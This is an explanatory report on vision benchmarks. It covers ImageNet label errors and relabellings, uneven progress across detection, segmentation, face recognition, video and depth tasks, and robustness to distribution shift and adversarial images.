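GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points from the new labels, DINOv3 1.2 and EVA-02 only 0.05. EVA-02's total hardly moved because it gained points for valid answers that the old labels had marked wrong, but lost about as many for repeating the old labels' errors. On the wrongly labelled images, GPT-5.4 beat EVA-02 by about ten points, although it was far behind on the other images. Part of its deficit may come from matching free answers to class names, so its score of 77.6% may understate how well it recognises images.

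The correction also reversed some rankings. On the old labels, EfficientNetV2 led SigLIP2-g, a model trained on pictures and their captions, by 87.1% to 86.7%. On the corrected labels, SigLIP2-g led by 89.0% to 88.2%. Because label errors can reverse a ranking like this, a gap of a point or less doesn't reliably show which model is better at recognising images.

### Why a score above 88% includes mistakes

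According to the new labels, the old label is correct for 43,964 of the 50,000 images, or 87.9%. A model that never named an absent object could therefore score at most 87.9% on the old labels. EVA-02 scored 90.7%, or about 45,370 images, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the old label on at least 1,400 images.

The scores in the table raise this minimum. On the 43,964 images with a right label, EVA-02 named a valid class about 42,570 times. At least 2,800 or so of the other answers counted as correct in its 90.7% score must therefore have matched wrong labels. That means EVA-02 repeated at least 46% of the wrong labels, which contributed at least 5.6 percentage points to its score. These figures assume that the team scored all 50,000 images by the same rule as the 48,114.

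About half of those points come from images with no valid class. Subtracting one set of scores from the other suggests that EVA-02 gave the old label on about 75% of these images and GPT-5.4 on about 40%. Such a match is not necessarily a learned mistake, because a classifier has to choose one of the 1,000 classes, and "black-footed ferret" is the closest one for a domestic ferret. For wrongly labelled images that do have a valid class, the same arithmetic shows that EVA-02 repeated the wrong label at least a third of the time and DINOv3 at least a fifth. The minimum for GPT-5.4 is zero, because its old score can be explained without it repeating any wrong labels.

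The 88% figure is a ceiling, and a flawless recogniser would probably score well below it, because some pictures, like the one of the strawberry and the apple, have several valid labels and only one earns a point. Volkov and colleagues point out that the official label usually depends on the search term that first brought up the picture, and often doesn't describe the most prominent object. A recogniser that identified everything in each picture, but picked at random among the valid labels, would score only about 69%.

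EVA-02 must have matched the official label on at least 87% of the images where that label is one of several valid ones, whereas a random pick among the valid labels would match on about 39%. Prominence explains part of this gap, but on 323 images with several valid labels where annotators marked a single class as dominant, EVA-02 named that class less often than GPT-5.4 did (74% versus 80%). A high score on the old labels therefore reflects both recognition and knowledge of ImageNet's labelling habits, and near 90%, much of the remaining improvement would come from learning those habits. The 92.4% reported for OmniVec would require even more agreement with wrong labels, worth at least 4.5 points.

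### The images that every classifier misses

If the test still had much to teach, the pictures that defeat every model should be hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked this by running 66 public classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the 50,000 validation images. All 66 missed the official label on 1,892 images. The ReImageNet annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of them had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images. (The overall figure is a little below 12% because Guo set aside images that the annotators had marked as unsure.)

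Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. For 71% of the images, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Only 11%, or about 200 images (0.4% of the validation set), were clear failures, in which the label was correct, the picture had one labelled object, and no model named it.

Wrong labels also account for a growing share of mistakes as models improve, from 18% of AlexNet's to 42% of those made by the most accurate classifier in the group. Some increase is inevitable, because better models make fewer ordinary errors but are still marked wrong when they correctly identify a mislabelled image. This wears the test out, because better object recognition can fix a smaller share of the remaining mistakes than it could in 2012.

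The 1,892 images are not a representative sample of ImageNet's bad labels, because an image was counted as solved and left out if even one classifier had learned to repeat its wrong label. Guo also counts a label as correct whenever the named object is present, even in a crowded scene, so the 61% leaves out many images whose label was an arbitrary choice.

### How far the relabellings agree

These results depend on ReImageNet, which also has errors. Its seven annotators all have European backgrounds, and none are wildlife experts. The suggestions on their screens may also have influenced them. One wrong class definition affects every picture in the class. The project covers only the validation set, so it doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong.

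Earlier attempts to correct ImageNet's labels often disagreed. Kisel and colleagues compared them and found that more than one study had reviewed about 57% of the validation images. Only 33% of the whole validation set received identical labels from every study that reviewed them. Where the studies agreed, the original label was right for nearly 94% of the images.

Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The two agree on whether to reject the old label for 86% of the images. More labels are rejected in ReaL (15.7%) than in ReImageNet (11.1%). Of the 48,912 images compared, 3,008 have labels that are rejected in both, 2,402 only in ReImageNet, and 4,448 only in ReaL.

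The highest score a model can reach without copying labelling mistakes depends on how many labels are wrong. That limit is about 88% by ReImageNet's count and about 84% by ReaL's. If only the 6% of labels that both reject are wrong, the limit would be 94%, and a score of 91% would no longer prove that a model had copied mistakes. This is the weakest point in the argument, and no one has yet settled the correct labels for the disputed images.

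Two facts still suggest that the copying is real. Some labels are clearly wrong, such as those in a canoe class made up entirely of kayaks. EVA-02 also matches only 46% to 69% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects, compared with about 97% of undisputed labels for pictures with one object. If most of the rejected labels were right, these rates should be similar, so many of the rejected labels must be wrong unless their pictures are unusually difficult.

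The finding about universally missed images is less sensitive to the choice. By ReaL, 69% of them have wrong labels instead of 61%.

### Errors in tests built from ImageNet

Researchers responded to high ImageNet scores by building new tests based on it, but these have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues used two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, to estimate how many. When the two models gave the same answer on ImageNet, it was wrong about 5% of the time, judged by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new pictures collected by the original procedure, the shared answer contradicted the official label 11% of the time. The team attributes the excess to at least 436 wrong labels. Across six such tests, the rate of contradiction was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on comparable ImageNet classes.

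They call these counts lower bounds, which is true only if the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new pictures than on the old ones. Some of the tests consist of sketches or pictures chosen because they fool models, and shared mistakes are probably more common on these, so the counts could be too high.

Pictures with several valid labels also affect comparisons between tests. Models score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to such pictures. By their count, 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 have several valid labels, against 16% in ImageNet. Across the 315 models they tested, the drop was roughly 6 to 14 points when only the official label counted as correct, and 0 to 11 points when any valid label did.

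That contrast is probably too large, because the two percentages come from different relabelling projects. As Anzaku and colleagues note, an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found 34.4% and 30.0%, and ReImageNet's figure for the original set is 33.3%. If the ImageNetV2 project assigned labels more generously, counting any of them as correct would narrow the gap even if the images in both sets were equally crowded. Some of the drop is therefore an artefact of scoring, but how much is uncertain.

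Tests built from images that models get wrong can have the worst labels. ImageNet-Hard keeps pictures that a well-known image model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those had no correct label among the accepted answers. Adding the newly found classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But accepting only the classes that are in the picture, and dropping pictures with none, raised it only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also lost points it had gained from wrong labels.

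Selecting failures doesn't always have this effect. ImageNet-A also contains pictures that a model got wrong, but people then chose the clear ones by hand. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, checked a sample of 200 pictures and could not decide on 60. Of the rest, the annotator judged 10% mislabelled, about the same as in ImageNet. Depending on the undecided pictures, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

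### The real errors that remain

A worn-out test can still contain images that classifiers really do get wrong. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that both ReImageNet and ReaL confirm as showing only the labelled object. On these, 36 models not used in the selection averaged 44% accuracy, and the best reached 70%. The older classifiers could have averaged at most 24%, because at least 50 of the 66 missed each image. Some of that improvement is automatic, since any new group of models will do better on images selected for another group's failures.

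Cropping photographs to single objects exposes more errors. Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object, with as much background as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on these regions. On tight crops around every labelled object, many of them small, it was 58.0%. Part of the fall comes from the unfamiliar framing, since the network had learned from whole photographs. The network also has only one chance to be right on a crop, rather than the several it gets on a whole photograph with several labelled objects.

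## Which other vision tasks improved most, and which least?

The ImageNet test measures how well a system names what is in a picture. Other long-running tests cover finding each object, recognising a particular person, following a movement and judging a distance, and progress on them has been uneven. Face recognition improved most, with failed searches of police photographs falling by 94% between 2013 and 2018. Depth estimation from a single photograph has also improved quickly since 2020. Object detection improved sharply when convolutional networks arrived, but since 2023 the best scores in detection and in pixel-by-pixel segmentation have barely moved.

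### Object detection and average precision

A detector has to draw a box around every object of certain kinds and name each one. The scorer compares each box with one that a person drew, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. PASCAL VOC, the leading detection test when deep learning arrived, accepts a box if the IoU is above 0.5.

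A detector also gives each box a confidence, and the usual score, average precision, depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. Suppose the test photographs contain four dogs and a detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the other two are wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, so it is 1/1 at the first dog found, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth dog, which counts as zero. The average over the four dogs is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69%. If the detector had ranked both wrong boxes last, the same five boxes would have scored 75%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all classes.

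PASCAL VOC scores had almost stopped rising before researchers applied deep learning to object detection. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) say that the gains from 2010 to 2012 were small and came from combining existing systems or making minor changes to them. Their system, R-CNN, ended the plateau. It uses an existing program to propose about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. It then stretches each region to a fixed size, runs it through a close copy of AlexNet and passes the resulting 4,096 numbers to a simple classifier for each class. When several boxes for the same class overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps the one with the highest score.

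On the 2010 edition of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7%, against 40.4% for the best earlier system. A fairer comparison is with a system that used the same region proposals but hand-designed features, and scored 35.1%. Without its final step, which adjusts the edges of each box, R-CNN still scored 50.2%, so learned features account for most of the difference between the two systems.

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled boxes to train such a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues therefore trained R-CNN's network first on the ImageNet contest images and then on regions from PASCAL VOC, and the second stage added 8 points. A convolutional network was not enough by itself, since most entrants in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest used one too. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on that test, while the next best system scored 24.3%. The gain varied greatly by object. Average precision rose from 40.4%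 to 70.0% for dogs, but only from 35.5% to 35.9% for bottles.

COCO, a 2014 test with more crowded scenes, later became the standard. It averages the score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of vision tests. A detector whose boxes were all 20 pixels off, as in the example above, would pass only four of the ten thresholds. If it made no other mistakes, it would score 100% by the PASCAL VOC rule and 40% by COCO's.

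In a comparison by *DINOv3* (2025), the best COCO score from 2023 was 65.9%, and the paper's own system reached 66.1% two years later. That system is built on Meta's DINOv3, the label-free network from the ImageNet relabelling, which has 6.7 billion weights and learned from about 1.7 billion images. The paper calls COCO "mostly saturated". That may be right even at 66%, because at the strictest threshold a box in the example would fail if it were three pixels off, and two careful annotators could easily differ by that much. But measuring how much of the missing 34% comes from detector errors would require a relabelling like ImageNet's.

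### Segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a system assigns a class such as road, sky or person to every pixel. The usual score is again IoU, computed here on pixels. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the system and the annotator assigned to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. The final score is the average over all classes.

Convolutional networks at first improved segmentation less than detection. Girshick and colleagues adapted R-CNN to PASCAL VOC's segmentation task and scored 47.9%, which they describe as competitive with other methods, whereas the same features had put them far ahead in detection. R-CNN classifies whole regions, which suits boxes better than outlines. In later systems, the network output a class for every pixel directly.

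ADE20k, a common test today, has 150 classes but only about 20,000 training images. Gains on it had slowed to almost nothing by 2023. In the *DINOv3* comparison, the best system from 2022 scored 62.8% and the best from 2023 scored 63.0%. The 2025 system built on DINOv3 also scored 63.0%, although its main network was more than four times as large as that of the 2023 system.

### Face recognition

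A face search program takes a photograph and ranks the people in a database by how closely they resemble it. It misses when the right person is in the database but not ranked first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests on photographs that it keeps from developers, so they can't tune their programs to the test images.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) exactly repeated a 2013 test that searched police mugshots of 1.6 million people. The lowest miss rate of any program fell from 4.1% in October 2013 to 0.23% in June 2018. The error halved about 0.9 times a year, faster than the 0.73 times a year that ImageNet contest winners averaged from 2012 to 2015. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading company's misses had fallen by only about 30% in total, and those of other active developers by around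 10%.

Grother and colleagues attribute the change to developers replacing their old methods with convolutional networks. NIST can't look inside the programs it tests, so it depends on developers for this explanation. But by 2018 at least 28 developers had outperformed the best program of 2013, which fits a change of method across the industry better than one company's discovery.

The improvement was smaller under stricter conditions. Many uses of face search, such as checking driving licence applications for duplicates, need a program to return no match when the person isn't in the database. When NIST allowed a false alarm in only 1 of 1,000 searches for people not in the database, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a cut of 84%.

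Gains on mugshots slowed after about 2021. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reported miss rates approaching 0.1% in a database of 12 million people. In 2023 the leading program had a match rate of 99.88%, or a miss rate of 0.12%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Grother and colleagues attribute most of the remaining misses to ageing, facial injury and poor pictures. Identical twins cause confident matches with the wrong person.

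In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) compared the ten best programs of the previous three years on NIST's public leaderboard with the ten best older ones. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition. The programs had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged, but errors fell by about a third on border photographs, about a quarter on pictures from border kiosks, and more than two-thirds on faces turned over 45 degrees from the camera. A slowdown of the whole method would probably have affected the turned faces too, so it seems more likely that mugshot accuracy stalled because it was already near its limit.

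Programs also had much more room to improve on the harder photographs. In 2021 even the more accurate programs often missed over 20% of searches with kiosk photographs, in which faces tilted downwards or ran off the edge of the picture. Surveillance and news footage was harder still. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same six video collections, allowing the same number of false alarms in each. The miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in an airport concourse, from 45% to almost zero at a luggage point, and from 62% to 20% in television journalism, where people often face away from the camera.

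Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that NIST suspended its face tests in August 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new image collections. Error rates from before and after the pause may therefore not be exactly comparable. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, has since announced over 40% fewer errors in NIST's border search than with its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but like Klare's comparison, it indicates that border photographs still leave room for progress.

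### Action recognition in video

In action recognition, a system assigns one label to the action in a short video clip and is scored on top-1 accuracy. A single frame is sometimes enough to identify the action. A frame of someone in a pool with a cap and goggles is probably from a clip of swimming. But a frame of a hand on a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the person is opening or closing it.

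The *DINOv3* paper tested eight networks on clips of both kinds. Each network stayed fixed, and only a small classifier on top of it learned the action labels. Kinetics-400, a test with 400 classes, depends mostly on recognising the objects in view. DINOv3 was 88.2% accurate on it, while V-JEPA 2, a network designed for video, came last with 84.3%. Something-Something V2 depends more on movement, and there V-JEPA 2 came first with 75.4%, followed by DINOv3 with 70.8%. DINOv3 describes each frame separately, so the small classifier has to detect any movement.

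The largest gain on the movement test therefore came from a network made for video. A long-run comparison is harder, because both tests date from 2017 and have no baseline from before deep learning. UCF101, a test from 2012, no longer separates the models well, since all eight scored between 92.5% and 94.2%.

### Depth from one photograph

A depth estimator outputs a distance for every pixel of a single photograph. The overall scale is uncertain from the picture alone, since a toy car close to the camera can look like a real car further away. Tests of relative depth therefore fit all the estimates together to the measured distances before scoring them. Scores include the average error as a percentage of the true distance and the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

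The *DINOv3* comparison starts with MiDaS, a system from 2020. On indoor photographs from the NYUv2 collection, MiDaS had an average error of 11.1%, and Depth Anything V2 cut this to 4.4% in 2024. Depth Anything V2's main innovation was training on computer-generated scenes, where the exact depth of every pixel is known. It also started from the weights of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Replacing these with DINOv3's lowered the error only to 4.3%, so gains on this collection had slowed by 2024. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the average error fell from 23.6% to 7.3% over the same five years.

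Error has fallen much less on DIODE, another dataset. The average error was 33.2% for MiDaS and 25.6% for the DINOv3 system, and an older system from 2021 still has the lowest error, 18.2%.

### The tasks side by side

The table gives every result as an error (its distance from a perfect score) and is sorted by the share of the earlier error that later systems removed.

| Task and test | What counts as error | Earlier error | Later error | Share removed |
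|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search, 1.6 million mugshots | missed searches | 4.1% (2013) | 0.23% (2018) | 94% |
| Depth, NYUv2 | pixels off by more than a factor of 1.25 | 11.5% (2020) | 2.0% (2025) | 83% |
| Face search, television journalism | missed searches | 62% (2015) | 20% (2024) | 68% |
| Depth, DIODE | pixels off by more than a factor of 1.25 | 28.5% (2020) | 17.8% (2025) | 38% |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC 2010 | 100% minus mAP | 59.6% (best before R-CNN) | 46.3% (R-CNN) | 22% |
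| Video, Kinetics-400 | wrong labels | 14.4% (DINOv2) | 11.2% (2025) | 22% |
| Video, Something-Something V2 | wrong labels | 31.6% (DINOv2) | 24.6% (2025) | 22% |
| Detection, COCO | 100% minus average precision | 34.1% (2023) | 33.9% (2025) | 0.6% |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 100% minus mean IoU | 37.0% (2023) | 37.0% (2025) | 0% |

Only the mugshot and PASCAL VOC rows start from methods that predate deep learning. The PASCAL VOC row covers a single change of system, and later detectors did better. The COCO and ADE20k rows cover two recent years, so they show whether progress has continued, not how much these tasks have improved since 2012. The video rows come from small classifiers on fixed networks, and fully trained systems may do better.

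The errors also differ in kind. A missed search is one definite failure, but a COCO error of 34% combines missed objects, false alarms, badly ranked confidence scores and slightly misplaced boxes, so it doesn't mean that the detector overlooks a third of the objects. The COCO and PASCAL VOC figures can't be compared either, because a box that passes on VOC may fail most of COCO's thresholds. The choice of measure matters even within one task. On NYUv2, depth systems removed 83% of the error measured by pixels beyond the limit, but 61% measured by average error.

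Given these limits, the table supports a rough ranking in which mugshot search and indoor depth improved fastest, and current detection and segmentation are improving slowest. Mugshot search and PASCAL VOC detection were both improving slowly around 2012, then improved sharply under a new method. Their earlier slowdowns came from hand-designed features, not from a limit in the tasks.

### What separates the fast tasks from the slow ones

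The ranking fits the amount of labelled data for each task fairly well. Grother and colleagues note that face recognition research moved from training on roughly 10,000 people to roughly 10 million. Computer-generated scenes gave depth systems plenty of exact labels. COCO has only 118,000 training images and ADE20k about 20,000, and a person had to draw every box or outline. But more labels don't always help. The DINOv3 segmentation system was trained on about 240,000 extra labelled images from two other collections before being trained on ADE20k, and only tied the 2023 score.

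Progress is also slower on tasks that need precise output. Girshick and colleagues found that badly placed boxes were R-CNN's most common error, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* reports large gaps between COCO scores at loose and strict thresholds. DINOv3's training gives more direct evidence. The network kept getting better at classifying whole images, but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Its descriptions of individual patches had become less local, so the description of one patch began to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image.

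Meta's researchers repaired this with Gram anchoring, which measures how similar each pair of image patches is in an earlier version of the network and penalises the current network when its similarities drift from those. Segmentation recovered within 10,000 training steps. Recognising what is in a picture and marking exactly where it is are therefore partly separate skills, and training that improves one can damage the other.

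Depth estimation also requires an answer for every pixel, so precision alone can't explain the table. Lenient scoring is part of the explanation. An estimate of 4.5 metres for a wall 4 metres away counts as correct, while a box that is off by a similar proportion would fail COCO's stricter thresholds. Geometry looks much harder when the tolerance is small. In one test, a system compares two photographs of a room and works out how the camera moved between them. The version with DINOv3 scores 56 out of 100 when errors of up to 10 degrees earn credit, but 35 when the limit is 5 degrees.

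The clearest difference between tasks at the top and bottom of the table is whether the right answer depends on the annotator. A mugshot belongs to one person, and a wall is a certain distance from the camera, but the edge of a bush or the line between a pavement and a path is partly a matter of judgement. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, call labels for such boundaries expensive and ambiguous. As with ImageNet's wrong labels, the ambiguity affects both training and scoring.

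However, a definite answer seems to speed up progress only when the picture contains enough information to find it. Having one was not enough for the kiosk photographs, which each belong to one person, or for DIODE, which has measured distances. The best programs often failed on the kiosk photographs, where part of the face may be missing.

Networks that learn from still images have difficulty with motion. Moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3 removed 18% of the error on Kinetics-400 but only 8% on Something-Something V2, which depends more on motion. V-JEPA 2 removed 22% of the error on Something-Something V2, so the difficulty comes largely from how the networks learn rather than from the task. The depth results show that geometry in general has not been an obstacle.

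Nine rows are too few to separate these causes cleanly, especially as they tend to occur together. Tasks where the outlines are ambiguous also require precise outlines, which are expensive to label, so the datasets stay small.

### Have general-purpose models restarted the slow tasks?

Until recently, researchers built leading detectors and segmentation systems by adjusting an entire network to each task. The newer approach is to train one large network on images in general, leave it fixed, and add a small part for each task. The DINOv3 detector has only 100 million trainable weights on top of its fixed network, while its rivals have at least 300 million.

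This has done more to make good results easier to achieve than to raise the best scores. The DINOv3 detector beat the best earlier systems on COCO by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and DINOv3 tied the best on ADE20k. The detector led by 2.4 points on a version of COCO with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which suggests that detectors are still improving in ways the main test barely measures. Mid-sized networks also gained more. With fixed weights, the mid-sized DINOv3 scored 54.9% on ADE20k, compared with 48.8% for the DINOv2 network of the same class. That is a large gain for a system that needs little compute, but the score is still eight points below the record.

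Much of the recent progress in depth estimation comes from general-purpose networks. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists several leading systems that start from DINO weights, including the Depth Anything series. Fu and colleagues went further with LingBot-Vision, a network with 1 billion weights. During training, the network predicts where the boundaries in an image are. The program then hides the patches that contain those boundaries, so the network has to reconstruct them from their surroundings. Ordinary training hides patches at random, and most of those are flat areas that are easy to guess from their neighbours.

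LingBot-Vision had the best NYUv2 depth accuracy of the general-purpose networks that Fu and colleagues compared, including DINOv3, which is about seven times as large. A smaller version with 0.3 billion weights matched DINOv3. In segmentation, LingBot-Vision only matched existing specialised networks, even though its training focused on boundaries.

Performance on video tasks has also improved. In one kind of tracking test, the system receives the outline of an object in the first frame and must follow that object through the clip. With no training on video, DINOv3 scored 83.3% on the DAVIS collection, compared with 76.6% for DINOv2. On MOSE, a harder collection, the score rose from 48.5% to 55.6%, still only a little over half the maximum.

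## Where do vision systems still fail on images people find easy?

Most of the tests in the last two sections use pictures much like the ones the systems learned from, so a high score can hide mistakes that few people would make. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in photographs taken under unusual conditions, images altered to fool a network, and simple puzzles about lines and shapes. In 2019 most networks did poorly on photographs of household objects in odd positions, but these now cause few problems. Most multimodal models still failed the puzzles in January 2026, but by August a mid-sized model could solve 86% of them with the help of a programming tool. Progress on altered images has been slower, and the best classifier of 2024 still got about a quarter of them wrong on a standard test.

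### New photographs of familiar objects

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. By 2019 researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet images, and some suspected that the winning designs suited those images and little else. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set, ImageNetV2. They collected new photographs from Flickr and had online workers confirm what each one showed. For each class they then picked ten pictures that workers had accepted about as often as the originals.

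Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, and top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the old one. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their networks to the old images, the newest models should have gained less on the new set. The team concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

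Much of ImageNetV2's extra difficulty came from how its pictures were chosen. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so luck affected how many accepted it. A picture that 8 out of 10 workers accept may have a true acceptance rate of only 70%, and this happens more often in a pool with many poor pictures, as the new pool had. Matching ImageNet's acceptance counts therefore left ImageNetV2 with less recognisable pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Wrong labels also add to the drop. Of the ImageNetV2 pictures that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 67% were mislabelled.

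Even so, the shift is partly real. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the 1,000 classes and accepted any valid label as correct. Their accuracy was the same on the old and new pictures, while every model did worse on the new ones.

ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), was a much harder test. In web photographs, a chair usually stands upright in a room and a hammer lies on a workbench, so a network can learn to rely on the usual pose and setting. To remove these cues, the team asked workers to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of them also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet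 Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, found that cropping each picture to the object recovered part of the loss, because many of the photographs also show other things, but that the networks still did badly.

Later networks have removed most of this gap. The table compares the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-101, a conventional network, with that of two networks that learned from pictures and captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, CLIP, and tested it alongside ResNet-101. The second is Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

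| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet labels | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

CLIP matched ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet but scored 40 points higher on ObjectNet, which includes objects in odd poses. By 2025 the error on ObjectNet had fallen from 67% to 12%. A higher score on ObjectNet than on ImageNet doesn't mean that odd poses have become easier than ordinary ones, because the two tests use different classes. The gap in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fell from 12 points to 6 with CLIP and has hardly changed since, possibly because much of the remaining gap comes from the test itself.

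CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in several ways, including its use of captions, its training method and its 400 million training pictures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and found that the diversity of the training pictures accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. A large web collection contains many more chairs on their sides than ImageNet does, so ObjectNet differs less from CLIP's training pictures than from those of the 2019 networks. Training on diverse web pictures may help less with subjects that are rare on the web, such as scans from an unfamiliar make of medical scanner.

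### Images altered to fool a network

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph it had previously classified correctly. Images altered this way are called adversarial images. The change looks like faint noise, but random noise of the same strength rarely has any effect.

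Simple arithmetic suggests why. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them moves the network's score for the right class up or down by 0.01. If the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 times the square root of 3,072, or 0.55. If every change is chosen to lower the score, it falls by about 31. Real networks are not this simple, but they do add up thousands of small contributions, so many coordinated changes can matter even when each is invisible.

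Researchers measure resistance to adversarial attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test images a classifier still gets right when a program searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The search has to be thorough, because a weak one makes a poor defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one in part. RobustBench, a public ranking that began in 2020, therefore tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks.

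The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures with their correct labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Later gains came largely from more training pictures. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled pictures in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added millions of computer-generated ones in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found better ratios of network size to data in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) improved on Bartoldson's network by suppressing small variations in its internal signals.

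| Year | Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Typical undefended network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The error on altered pictures fell from 56% to 25% in seven years. Up to 2019 it was falling fast enough to halve about every 4.3 years, but after that the pace slowed to a halving about every 7 years. Networks built only for ordinary pictures had reached 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2020. Making networks resistant to alterations also makes them less accurate on unaltered pictures, where they get about 6% wrong instead of 0.5%.

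The test itself causes some of the remaining errors. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a 3% change can sometimes make one look like a different object to people too. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy on the full test would level off near 90%. If so, a perfect score is out of reach, but the test is not yet saturated, because the 2024 record is still about 15 points below human performance.

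These figures also cover only a narrow kind of attack. The program that searches for changes usually has full access to the network, which an outsider would not have. But a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may have no defence against other alterations, such as a rotation or a sticker on the object. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would be fooled, although it tracks progress on one well-defined problem well.

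### Lines, counts and positions in multimodal models

A multimodal model can describe a photograph fluently and still miscount the objects in it or misjudge which of two is closer. *BLINK*, by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), was an early test of such judgements. Its 3,807 multiple-choice questions cover 14 tasks, including counting, judging which of two marked points is nearer to the camera, and finding the same point in two views of an object. People answered 95.7% correctly. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, got 51.3%, not far above the 38.1% expected from guessing. By 2025, leading models were scoring around 70%.

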